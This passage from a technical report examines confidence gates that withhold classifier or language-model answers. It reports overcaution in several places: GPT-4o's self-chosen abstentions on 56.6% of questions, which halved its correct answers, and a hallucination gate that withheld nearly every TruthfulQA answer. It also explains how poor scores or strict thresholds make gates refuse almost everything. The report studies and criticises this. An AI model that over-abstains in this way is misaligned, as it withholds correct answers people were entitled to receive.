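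Counts worked when the shortage of data was the problem. For new users, withholding 25% of the predictions lowered the error from 1.057 to 1.012 without a violation. For new films, the error fell only from 1.068 to 1.062, with one violation too small to matter. Doku then trained the model on older ratings and tested it on later ones:

| Score used to withhold | Error, none withheld | Error, 25% withheld | Violations in five steps |
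|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.027 | 1.028 | 3 |
| Number of past ratings | 1.027 | 1.035 | 3 |
| How recent the ratings are | 1.027 | 1.018 | 2 |
| Learned prediction of large errors | 1.027 | 1.016 | 1 |
| Disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.001 | 1 |

With rating counts as the confidence score, the error fell to 1.021 when the gate withheld 10% of the predictions, then rose above its starting value as the gate withheld more. A user with hundreds of old ratings gets a high count even if their tastes have changed. Adding counts to the recency score made it worse, with three or four violations depending on the model that combined them. Re-estimating the thresholds on recent ratings didn't help either, because moving a threshold cannot reorder the cases. It produced 14 violations over four successive blocks of the test data, compared with 11 for fixed thresholds.

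These results are suggestive but limited. With only five steps, a random score will often produce two or three violations, so the number of violations is a rough measure. The errors are clearer evidence that counts did harm and ensembles helped, but the ensemble's improvement was only about 2%. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under change comes mainly from this one dataset.

The e-commerce tests sorted shopping sessions into high, medium and low tiers by a learned score. In data from the advertising company Criteo, 14.5% of high-tier sessions ended in a conversion such as a purchase, compared with 7.6% of medium-tier and 4.8% of low-tier sessions. Under an earlier score with hand-set weights, low-tier sessions had converted more often than medium-tier ones (9.3% compared with 6.9%). Fitting the weights to data corrected the order, so the problem was in the score. Conversion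 rates also followed the expected order in two other shopping datasets, Yoochoose and RetailRocket, although RetailRocket's low tier was empty. These tests are weak evidence about a classifier's confidence because they measure how often customers convert, not how often predictions are right. A classifier could be both confident and correct in predicting that a customer will buy nothing.

The clinical test used a model closer to an ordinary classifier, which assigned 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV database to one of 12 care pathways. Its confidence score combined the margin between the top two pathways with the share of relevant features in the patient's record. Accuracy in the five confidence zones, from lowest to highest, was 23%, 36%, 65%, 86% and 94%. At a threshold of 0.6, the gate acted on about 800 stays with 86% accuracy. The model was right on about 3,480 stays, so the gate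 withheld roughly 80% of the right answers. That may still have been the best policy, since only about 30% of all withheld answers were right.

### Comparing scores on the same answers

Yadav and colleagues compared many scores on diffusion language models, which write by filling in a masked passage over several steps instead of adding one word after another. When they swapped characters in arithmetic word problems to imitate typing errors, the accuracy of one such model, LLaDA 8B, fell from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. They fitted the scores on 200 noisy prompts and tested them on 400 others.

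| Score | Answers generated | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own token confidence | 1 | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 1 | 0.133 | 0.575 |
| Detector of corrupted text | 1 | 0.012 | 0.533 |
| Hidden-state probe | 1 | 0.123 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with one extra sample | 2 | 0.394 | 0.711 |
| Probe combined with one extra sample | 2 | 0.181 | 0.754 |
| Agreement with ten extra samples | 11 | 0.117 | 0.842 |

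The best-calibrated score was among the worst for gating. The detector could distinguish noisy prompts from clean ones, but the test contained only noisy prompts.

At 50% coverage, accuracy was 0.425 when the gate used the model's own confidence and 0.505 when it used the probe, compared with 0.372 without a gate. The model answered about 149 of the 400 problems correctly. The gate using the model's own confidence kept about 85 of those correct answers and withheld the other 43%. The gate using the probe kept about 101 and withheld 32%, without generating any more text.

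The probe was less dependable on other tasks. It improved ranking on only five of eleven benchmarks, and on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, it lowered the AUROC by 0.070. When the researchers repeated the arithmetic experiment with four different draws of noise, the probe helped on three. They present the probe as evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the model's confidence, and they recommend sampling to anyone who can generate two or more extra answers.

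Sampling also has a weakness, which is that agreement among a model's repeated answers is only a weak to moderate sign that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured this on 265,000 samples. Participants in a graduate computer science course asked three OpenAI models each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

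GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. A model that makes the same mistake every time will have perfect agreement. A gate set at 80% agreement would have raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 48% to 52%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, the same gate would have acted on 59% of results and raised accuracy from 58% to 72%. Agreement was also more informative on AIME than on GPQA, probably because wrong answers are less likely to match when there are a thousand options instead of four. Ding found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options.

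Other comparisons don't agree on the best score. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of only 0.554. The spread of its token probabilities reached 0.701, and probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837 depending on where in the model they read. The same paper gives an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement across ten samples, but that score appears to count how many samples were correct, which a deployed gate couldn't know. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and the model's probability that its own answer was true, but on 50 GPQA questions, too few to identify the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the way researchers measure stated and token confidence can change which looks better, even when the answers are identical. An operator therefore has to compare candidate scores on the actual task.

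### Confidence as a cause of abstention

If a language model decides whether to answer, its internal confidence may act as a gate even if no one built one. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. They first recorded each model's confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions again and let it abstain. In the prompt, they warned the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

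GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or the ease of finding relevant information did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. Abstaining raised the accuracy of its answers only from 63.7% to 69.1% and reduced the number of correct answers from 637 to 300. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so an external threshold on those probabilities would probably have given much higher accuracy at the same coverage.

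To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model. They calculated the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the low-confidence setting greatly reduced coverage for a small gain in accuracy. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift of confidence between answering and abstaining, and most of the rest from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

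In all four models analysed, stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after controlling for token probabilities. Yet it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a signal can influence abstention more than its accuracy justifies. Probes did no better than token probabilities here. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROC was 0.59 for probes and 0.62 for token probabilities. These probes read the hidden states before the model answered, whereas Yadav and colleagues read the answer itself, which may explain part of the difference.

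Asaria and colleagues tested whether a model's own uncertainty could replace labelled data in teaching it to abstain. They ranked questions by average token log-probability and trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the lowest-ranked ones. On six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROC of this score ranged from 0.725 to 0.858. At roughly the same coverage, these models and others trained on labelled errors showed no detectable difference in error rate on the questions they answered. The methods may still differ, because the test had only 700 questions and each model was trained once.

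Both methods withheld many answers. Coverage for the label-free models ranged from 8% to 38%. The model with the highest coverage, Llama-3.1-8B, answered about 32% of the questions correctly, down from 56% before training. Confident errors remained the main weakness. In the researchers' analysis of failures, 36% of all questions received a wrong answer with a confidence score too high to be flagged. That figure must come from a more permissive threshold, because fewer than one question in ten received a wrong answer at the reported coverages.

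### Checking the score before setting a threshold

Doku recommends testing a score on held-out data before using it in a gate. The operator needs labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier or fit the score. The test data must also include the classifier's answers to cases that the gate would withhold. If conditions change over time, the cases should be more recent than the training data. A test on a random sample of old cases would not have shown that observation counts failed on later film ratings.

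The operator sorts the cases by score, divides them into bands and calculates the share of correct answers in each. No band, or run of neighbouring bands, should be more accurate than all the higher-scoring cases taken together. A useless score can pass this test, so the operator should also calculate the AUROC and compare the gate with one that withholds the same number of cases at random.

In a small sample, a lower-confidence band can look more accurate than a higher one by chance. In the running example, band 2 is 95% accurate and band 3 is 90% accurate. With only 40 labelled cases from each, band 3 would look more accurate about one time in seven. The operator should therefore label more cases before replacing the score. If the inversion persists, Doku suggests retraining the score or merging the affected bands.

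A score that passes can still be badly calibrated. If it is, the operator can set the cut-off directly on the labelled cases, or use the measured share of right answers in each band as the probability that an answer in that band is right. With the badly scaled score in the example, a value of 0.38 would correspond to a 90% chance of being right, which is above the cost-based threshold of 0.81. A value of 0.37 would correspond to a 75% chance, which is below the threshold.

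## Why gates that look only at the raw input can end up refusing almost everything

A raw-input score doesn't depend on the classifier's answer, so it can fall when the input changes but the answer doesn't. It can also stay high while the answers get worse, as the count of past ratings did in Doku's film tests. Either fault can lead to a gate that withholds nearly everything. Most of this explanation is arithmetic, and experiments have tested only parts of it.

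### A score unrelated to the answer

Suppose an operator gates the thousand cases of the running example on image sharpness, and the classifier is right equally often on sharp and blurred images. Withholding by sharpness is then no better than withholding at random, and the expected error rate on the accepted cases stays at 16.2% at every threshold. The operator wants a selective risk of 5% or less, so they raise the threshold and measure again. The risk doesn't change, so they raise the threshold further.

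If the operator requires at least 100 graded cases before trusting a measured error rate, the search will almost certainly end with a gate that withholds everything. A random 100 cases contain about 16 errors on average, and the chance that they contain five or fewer is less than one in a thousand. Without such a minimum, the search usually stops at a run of right answers at the top of the ranking, about five cases long on average. The measured error rate on that run is zero, but the classifier will be wrong on 16.2% of new cases that score as high.

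With the five confidence bands, the same classifier met this target at 56% coverage and a total cost of 2,232, compared with 3,800 for a gate that withholds everything. The problem is the raw-input score, so changing the threshold won't fix it. Methods that guarantee a cap on risk have the same problem because they also can only choose a threshold.

Few real scores are completely useless. Blur causes some errors, and raising the threshold on a score that is weakly linked to errors will lower the risk a little. But if no threshold lowers the risk to the target, the search still ends with the gate refusing almost everything.

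### Small changes across many inputs

Measuring distance from the training data also causes problems when an input consists of many numbers, as an image does, because changes too small to matter in any one number can add up to a large change in distance.

Suppose each case has $d$ independent inputs, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The centre of the training data is then 0.5 on every input. The gate measures each case's distance from that centre and withholds the 5% farthest away. After deployment, a slightly worse sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every input.

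The squared distance is a sum with one term per input:

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Each term has a mean of 1/12 and a variance of 1/180. When $d$ is large, $D^2$ follows roughly a normal distribution, so the gate's cut-off is at $d/12 + 1.645\sqrt{d/180}$. The noise adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the mean of each term and raises its standard deviation from 0.0745 to 0.0800. The share of noisy cases that the gate withholds is therefore

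$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1226 - 0.0025\sqrt{d}}{0.0800}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Number of inputs | Typical distance, clean | Cut-off | Typical distance, noisy | Noisy cases withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.89 | 3.09 | 2.93 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 9.13 | 9.34 | 9.26 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 28.87 | 29.08 | 29.30 | 94% |

In every row the noise increases the typical distance by 1.5%. In absolute terms, that shift grows from 0.04 to 0.43, eventually exceeding the gap between the typical clean case and the cut-off, which stays at about 0.21.

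The gap stays small because, with many inputs, nearly all cases lie at almost the same distance from the centre. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu cite a theorem that shows this for the normal distribution in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling* (2017). If each of $d$ independent inputs has a variance of one, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, and the shell gets no thicker as $d$ grows. A small shift outwards therefore moves most cases out of the shell.

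The noise may have little effect on the classifier's answers. Suppose the true class depends only on whether the first input is above 0.5, and the classifier has learned exactly that rule. The noise then changes its answer on about 4% of cases, however many other inputs there are. With 10,000 inputs, the gate withholds about 944 of every 1,000 noisy cases, and the classifier's answer is right in about 906 of those. With the running example's costs, the gate's total is about 3,630, compared with 800 for acting on every case.

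The operator could reset the cut-off using noisy cases, which would bring the withheld share back to 5% and stop the mass refusals. But the gate would still choose which cases to withhold by distance, which is almost unrelated to whether this classifier is right.

These percentages are calculated for an artificial case. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other and brightness differs from one photograph to the next, so distances vary more than those in the table. A given amount of noise will therefore push fewer cases past the cut-off. An operator can measure the effect by adding realistic noise to past cases, then counting how many more the gate withholds and how many answers change.

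### Gaussian processes far from their data

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from labelled examples and attaches a variance to each estimate. A gate can use the variance as a measure of doubt. The method relies on a kernel, a formula for how much one case reveals about another. A common choice depends only on the distance between them:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

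The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The value of $k$ is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones.

With one labelled example and no noise in its label, the variance at a new case is $1-k^2$. It is 0.63 at a distance of one length scale, 0.98 at two and 0.9999 at three. Without any labels it is 1, so an example three length scales away barely reduces it. More examples don't help if all of them are that far away.

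When raw inputs have many dimensions, a new case is usually far from all the training cases relative to the length scale. In the example with 10,000 inputs, two randomly chosen clean cases lie about 41 apart, and even the nearest of a million training cases would lie about 40 away. With any length scale up to 10, the variance at a new case is above 0.999, so the gate treats every ordinary case as completely unfamiliar, even without noise or a faulty sensor. A length scale of 40 would avoid this, but then $k$ is between about 0.59 and 0.60 for nearly every pair of cases. The process can then hardly separate similar cases from dissimilar ones, and the score gives the operator little information.

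How far confidence falls depends on what the process assumes before it has any data. *Operational Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the process to estimate a correction to a neural network's own confidence, starting from an average of zero. Far from all labelled examples, the average correction returns to zero, which alone would leave the network's confidence unchanged, but the variance also returns to its starting value. Because confidence has to lie between 0 and 1, the method cuts the distribution off at those limits and uses the mean of what remains. With a starting variance of 1, as in the kernel above, a network confidence of either 0.95 or 1 becomes 0.54. A gate with the cost-based threshold of 0.81 would therefore withhold every case that far from the labelled examples.

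Li and colleagues run their process on the values in the network's last hidden layer rather than on raw inputs. They argue that it is very hard to model how the correctness of the answers to two images depends on the pixels. In the hidden layer, they found that a prediction is more likely to be right if it lies near another right one. They also divide the cases into clusters and fit a separate process in each.

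They tested the method on six tasks where the new data differed from the training data, and measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The method lowered the score by 16% to 79%. On one task, an image classifier's accuracy had dropped from 93% to 47% on pictures from a different collection, and the method lowered the Brier score from 0.474 to 0.101. The main comparison included two other methods that use the hidden layer and several that use only the network's output, but none that uses raw inputs, so the results support the choice of learned features but don't measure how much worse raw pixels would have been.

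### Missing fields and absent context

Some gates combine several signals and count a signal as zero when its data is missing. Suppose a score is the average of three signals, each between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.81. If one field is empty, the score can't exceed 0.67, so the gate withholds the case even if the other two signals are perfect. If the score is a product, a single zero makes it zero. When a supplier stops sending a field or a database connection fails, the gate can suddenly start refusing everything.

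Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate for language models with a signal of this kind. The first signal, $A$, is the agreement among three answers to the same question. The second, $P$, is the overlap in wording between the answers to the question and to a rephrased version of it. The third, $C$, is the share of the answer's content words that appear in a text supplied with the question. The gate computes

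$$S = 1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3}$$

and withholds the answer if $S$ is above 0.55. To pass, an answer therefore needs $A+P+C$ to be at least 1.35.

This score doesn't depend only on the raw input, because the first two signals come from the model's answers. But when there is no supplied text, $C$ is zero whatever the answer, so $A$ and $P$ must add up to at least 1.35. If the three answers all differ, $A$ is one third, and even a perfect $P$ leaves $S$ at 0.556, just over the limit. If two of the three agree, $P$ must be at least 0.68, which is a lot of shared wording for two free-text answers.

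Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that often draws out popular misconceptions, and gave them to three older OpenAI models without any accompanying text. The gate withheld 98 of GPT-4o mini's answers, 99 of GPT-4o's and all 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Without the gate, all three models answered every question. Hintsanen presents the result as an abstention floor that doesn't depend on the model's ability. *Hallucination as Misclassification*, an earlier version of the paper accepted by a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, makes the same claim.

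A gate that ignores whether the model can answer correctly would also be expected to refuse at the same rate regardless of the model's ability. The experiment can't show whether these refusals were mistakes, because it counted every answer as a hallucination without checking whether it was true. There is reason to think that many of the answers were true. The questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021) are meant to be answered without examples or supporting text. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model of 2021 answered 58% truthfully, though some of its truthful replies may have been noncommittal. If GPT-4o answered only 58 of Hintsanen's 100 questions truthfully, the gate withheld at least 57 of those answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a different set of 5,000 short trivia questions.

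In a separate test, Hintsanen gave the models ten questions together with a text that contained the answer, and the gate withheld none of the answers. For another ten questions, the models received two texts that contradicted each other and were supposed to abstain, but the gate let through seven answers from GPT-4o and seven from GPT-4o mini. The models consistently repeated one side, in words that appeared in one of the texts. Together, the tests suggest that the gate responds mainly to whether a matching text is present. Each group had only ten hand-written questions, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

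The refusals may be right for some products. A tool sold to lawyers as answering from their own documents should refuse if it has no document, even when the model could answer the legal question correctly without one. A general assistant isn't sold that way, so its operator could average only the signals that exist. With $A$ and $P$ alone and the same limit of 0.55, an answer would need a total of 0.90 instead of 1.35, and three differently worded answers could pass if $P$ reached 0.57. The operator would need to use graded answers to choose the new limit, since 0.55 may not suit two signals.

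### Distances that take the answer into account

Distance can be useful if the score takes the classifier's answer into account. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compute a trust score by dividing a case's distance to the nearest training example outside the predicted class by its distance to the nearest one inside it. A case that lies 2 units from the predicted class and 6 units from the closest alternative scores 3. If the distances are reversed, it scores one third, a sign that the classifier may have chosen the wrong class. Before measuring distances, the method can discard the most isolated training examples, which may be outliers.

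On five standard datasets with few inputs, the trust score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's confidence did, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It also did better than a similar ratio that compares the two nearest classes and ignores the classifier's prediction. Both ratios use the same raw inputs, so this comparison is some of the most direct evidence that a distance score works less well when it ignores the classifier's answer. The trust score's advantage over the classifier's confidence shrank as the researchers trained the classifier to higher accuracy.

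The results were much weaker on images. Jiang and colleagues computed the score on late layers of the network, not on pixels, and found little or no improvement over the network's own confidence on three collections of small images. They call the outcome on a fourth, the 100-class CIFAR-100, "essentially a negative result". They write that more heavily processed layers generally work better, but they saw little difference between the layers they tried on images.

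Their theory gives one reason to expect trouble when there are many inputs. The method has to learn where each class's examples are concentrated. With $D$ inputs and $n$ examples, part of the guaranteed limit on its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2D)}$. Halving that part takes 16 times as many examples with two inputs and about a million times as many with ten. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the rate improves if the data vary in only a few directions, as images of one kind of object may do.

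Noise also pulls the ratio toward 1. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, the noise adds about 25 to every squared distance. Distances of 2 and 6 become about 5.4 and 7.8, and the trust score falls from 3 to 1.45. The case is still closer to the predicted class, but a gate with a fixed threshold of 2 would now withhold it.

Distance within a learned representation can also predict errors without using the answer. In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) trained a network to compress and rebuild three-dimensional scans for slaughterhouse automation. The network rebuilt a new scan less accurately the further it lay from the nearest training scan in the compressed representation. The study was small, and it measured errors in rebuilding scans rather than in classifying them.

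### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

There is very little field evidence of a gate refusing almost everything for these reasons. The best-known related case, which refused a far smaller share of its inputs, is the quality filter in a Google system that classified photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The filter rejected photographs below a set level of quality.

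For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. They found that busy clinics with few resources struggled to produce photographs that met the system's quality thresholds. *MIT Technology Review* reported in April 2020 that the developers had trained the system on high-quality scans, while nurses often took photographs in poor light and scanned dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

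A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them through. They were especially frustrated when they believed that a rejected scan showed no disease and the appointment was unnecessary. The older process was also slow. Nurses had typically emailed normal-looking images in batches to an eye specialist, who replied within one to two weeks, according to Beede and colleagues.

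The rejection rate for images also understates the share of patients affected. If the clinic takes one photograph of each eye and the system rejects 20% of photographs, between 20% and 40% of patients have at least one photograph rejected. The share is 20% if a patient's two photographs are always rejected together, and 40% if they never are.

The nurses' complaints suggest over-abstention, but measuring it would require making the classifier grade the rejected photographs and having a specialist check its answers. Studies that exclude unreadable images can't be used to measure it either. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier validation with patients from the Thai screening programme, analysed only gradable images, 25,326 in total.

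Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) later published a larger trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting vision-threatening disease and found 91.4% of the patients who had it. The retina specialists who checked its readings were 93.5% accurate and found 84.8%. The system referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many referrals were due to unreadable photographs. The trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020, before the criticism appeared in print, so its results aren't evidence that anyone fixed the filter afterwards.

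### Names that look alike

Sanctions screening also scores raw input. Banks must not process payments for people and organisations on official sanctions lists, so their software compares the names in a payment with the listed names and holds the payment for a person to review if two names are similar enough. The comparison usually doesn't involve a classifier, and high similarity triggers the hold instead of preventing it. But like distance between images, the score measures how similar two inputs look, when the bank needs to know whether they refer to the same person or organisation. OpenSanctions (2026), a supplier of sanctions data, still describes name matching as the field's main method in *How LLMs are changing screening*.

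In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve Board staff working paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with several common string-matching methods. One of these, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. In their examples, "N.P.C. Int'l" is a plausible way to write "NPC International", while "NVC International" is a different organisation. Yet the false match is only one edit away from "NPC International", for a similarity of 94%, while the true match is 12 edits away, for a similarity of 29%. Any threshold low enough to hold the true match would therefore also hold the false one.

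Cleaning up abbreviations and punctuation before the comparison would help with this pair, and Allen and Hatfield also tested the string methods with a thorough clean-up. On the close cases, the string methods gave true and false matches about the same average score, while the language models scored the true matches clearly higher. Averaged over a range of realistic thresholds, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best string method and detected 11% more true matches. Smaller models from the same families produced 80% fewer false alarms, with the same gain in detection.

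The test contained 2,756 pairs of names or addresses, half of them true matches and half false. GPT-4o, which was not one of the models tested, helped write the close variants. In real payments, true matches are rare and most names don't resemble anything on a list, so the 92% may not hold there. A production system also has to search an entire list, while this test compared one pair at a time.

The string methods remain useful because they are fast, while the larger language models took more than 10,000 times as long. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade in which string matching handles the clear cases and a language model is used only for the uncertain ones. In their test, this cut running time by 45% compared with using language models alone, with no loss of accuracy.

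### Where input checks are useful

An input check is the right tool when the input can't produce a useful answer. If a camera has its lens cap on, the classifier's answer contains no information about the patient, so withholding it loses no right answers. The classifier's confidence may not help, because it can be very high for inputs unlike any in the training data.

In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) describe a classifier that used two distance sensors to predict whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right. Its training cases covered only a small part of the possible readings. It was almost 100% accurate on those cases and 66% accurate on test cases from elsewhere, yet its confidence remained very high outside the training region. To address this, they divide the range of possible inputs into boxes, score each box by how densely training cases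 fill it, and withhold cases that fall in the emptier boxes.

Most of the boxes in this example have very low scores, but Gu and Easwaran point out that this need not make the gate refuse everything. If the training cases are representative, few new cases will fall in the empty boxes, however many there are. An operator can check this before deployment by counting how many recent cases the gate would have withheld. Filling and inspecting the boxes is easy with two sensors but not with thousands of inputs.

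The same check can also accept cases it should withhold. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the clean cases lie about 28.9 from the centre, nearly all between 28.4 and 29.3. A plain grey image, with every input at 0.5, lies at distance zero, so a gate that withholds only distant cases treats it as the most typical image possible, even though it looks like no training case. Blur also shortens the distance. If each input becomes the average of four independent ones, the typical distance halves to 14.4, so heavily blurred cases pass while slightly noisy ones fail. A gate that also withheld cases unusually close to the centre would catch the grey and blurred images, but it would still refuse the slightly noisy cases by mistake.

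Using learned features does not fully solve the problem either. Subramanya and colleagues modelled how densely the training images fill the space of a network's final outputs, just before it turns them into probabilities. When they altered images to fool the network, their density-based confidence rose in 2,214 cases where it should have fallen, compared with 5,795 for the network's top-class probability. They also count it as a success when confidence falls steadily as they add noise or blur. For a gate, this is a success only if accuracy falls too, because lower confidence on images the network still recognises makes the gate withhold more correct answers.

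Learned features can also hide a fault in the input, because a network may discard information that did not help with its training task. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may give a picture of a fox features typical of a dog. Li and colleagues also expect their method to do no better than temperature scaling, and perhaps slightly worse, when a fault affects all cases in much the same way, as when part of every image is missing.

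## How a threshold set on past data can withhold too much

A gate can withhold far too many answers if its threshold is too strict, even when its confidence score ranks them well. Operators usually set the threshold on a calibration set of past cases. How strict it turns out to be depends on how many cases the set contains, whether a given score still corresponds to the same chance of being correct as when the cases were collected, and how many gates a task must pass.

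### Choosing a threshold that guarantees a risk

In the running example, the classifier makes 12 errors on the 400 cases in bands 1 and 2, a measured error rate of 3%. The true rate on new cases could be higher, because those 400 cases may have been unusually easy. An operator who has promised an error rate of 5% or less therefore needs an upper bound on the true rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a widely used procedure:

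1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence score.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted cases $n$ and the errors among them $k$.
3. Find the error rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only $\delta$, by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

4. Keep the lowest threshold for which $b$ is below the target.

With $\delta$ at 5%, the true error rate at any one threshold is below $b$ with 95% confidence. But an operator who tries many thresholds has many chances to pass a bad one by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit this by using a binary search, which tries only about ten thresholds for 1,000 cases, and dividing $\delta$ equally among them. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids dividing $\delta$ by testing thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and stopping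 at the first failure. The guarantee fails only if the first threshold with a true error rate above $b$ passes by luck, which has a probability of at most $\delta$.

| Bands acted on | Cases | Errors | Measured error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 and 2 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 600 | 32 | 5.3% | 7.1% |

With a 5% target, the fixed-order test passes the first two rows and stops at the third, so the gate acts on 40% of cases. At the costs used earlier (20 for an error and 3.8 for an escalation), the total is 2,520 per thousand cases. A gate that only had to meet the target on the measured error rate acted on 56% of cases, for a total of 2,232, so the guarantee adds 288 to the cost per thousand cases.

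Dividing $\delta$ equally among the ten thresholds makes the gate stricter still. Each threshold gets 0.5%, which raises the bound for bands 1 and 2 to about 6%. If the gate can cut only between bands, it now acts on band 1 alone, and the cost rises to 3,080. Coverage has halved because of the way the operator corrected for multiple tests, while the scores, data and target have stayed the same.

More labelled cases reduce this loss. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the fixed-order test would allow about 50% coverage, because the upper bound would be closer to the measured rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv's results show the same effect on image classifiers, with $\delta$ at 0.1%. To guarantee an error rate of 2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the search accepted only about 1,000 calibration cases, with a measured rate of 1.2%. On the much larger ImageNet collection,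 it accepted about 5,900 cases for the same target, and a measured rate of 1.6% was low enough.

Some methods instead limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, not just those answered. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), a language model answers a question several times and judges how similar its answers are. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes this system as abstaining when its confidence score is below a cut-off, chosen on calibration data to keep the hallucination rate under a limit. Abstentions are included in that rate and count as harmless.

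In the running example, a 5% limit of this kind allows roughly 50 errors per thousand cases. With the one error the method adds as a safety margin, bands 1 to 3 come to 33/1,001, or 3.3%, which is within the limit. The gate can therefore act on at least 60% of cases, compared with the 40% found above. But 5.3% of the answers it uses are wrong, and the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets rather than for 95% of them. An operator comparing two methods "at 5%" needs to check what each percentage measures.

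The guarantee also allows different scores, and the choice can affect how much is withheld. On a dataset with long answers, conformal abstention withheld significantly less when the score was based on similarity than when it was based on token probabilities. The two scores performed comparably on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

### An empty answer from a small sample

If the operator lowers the target from 5% to 1%, the gate in the example can't act on any case. Band 1 has a measured error rate of exactly 1%, but 2 errors in 200 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.1%, so the band can't meet any target below that. The operator then pays 3,800 to escalate every case.

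Band 1 would fail even with no errors, because 200 correct answers in a row only show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.5%. To certify an error rate of at most 1% at the same confidence, the operator needs $0.99^n \le 0.05$, which means 299 accepted cases with no errors. With one error, the operator needs 473 cases, and with two, 628.

So an empty result here means the sample is too small to show whether the classifier is good enough, and the operator can find out by grading more cases. If band 1's true error rate is 0.5%, a sample with 1,200 band 1 cases has a better than even chance of passing. Getting that many means grading about 6,000 cases in all, or fewer if the operator grades only cases with high scores. If the true rate is 1% or more, a larger sample will almost never pass, and the operator needs a better classifier, a better score or a different target.

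The order of the tests can leave the operator with no threshold even when there are enough data. Suppose the strictest threshold accepts only 25 calibration cases, all of them right. The upper bound on the error rate is still 11%, so a test for a 1% target fails at the first step and stops, even if the next threshold would have accepted 600 cases without an error. In an ImageNet test with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted cases. For a 1% target, the operator should start at a threshold that accepts at least 299 cases. The operator can find one in advance using unlabelled cases, since this requires only the scores. The method also allows several starting points if the operator divides $\delta$ among them.

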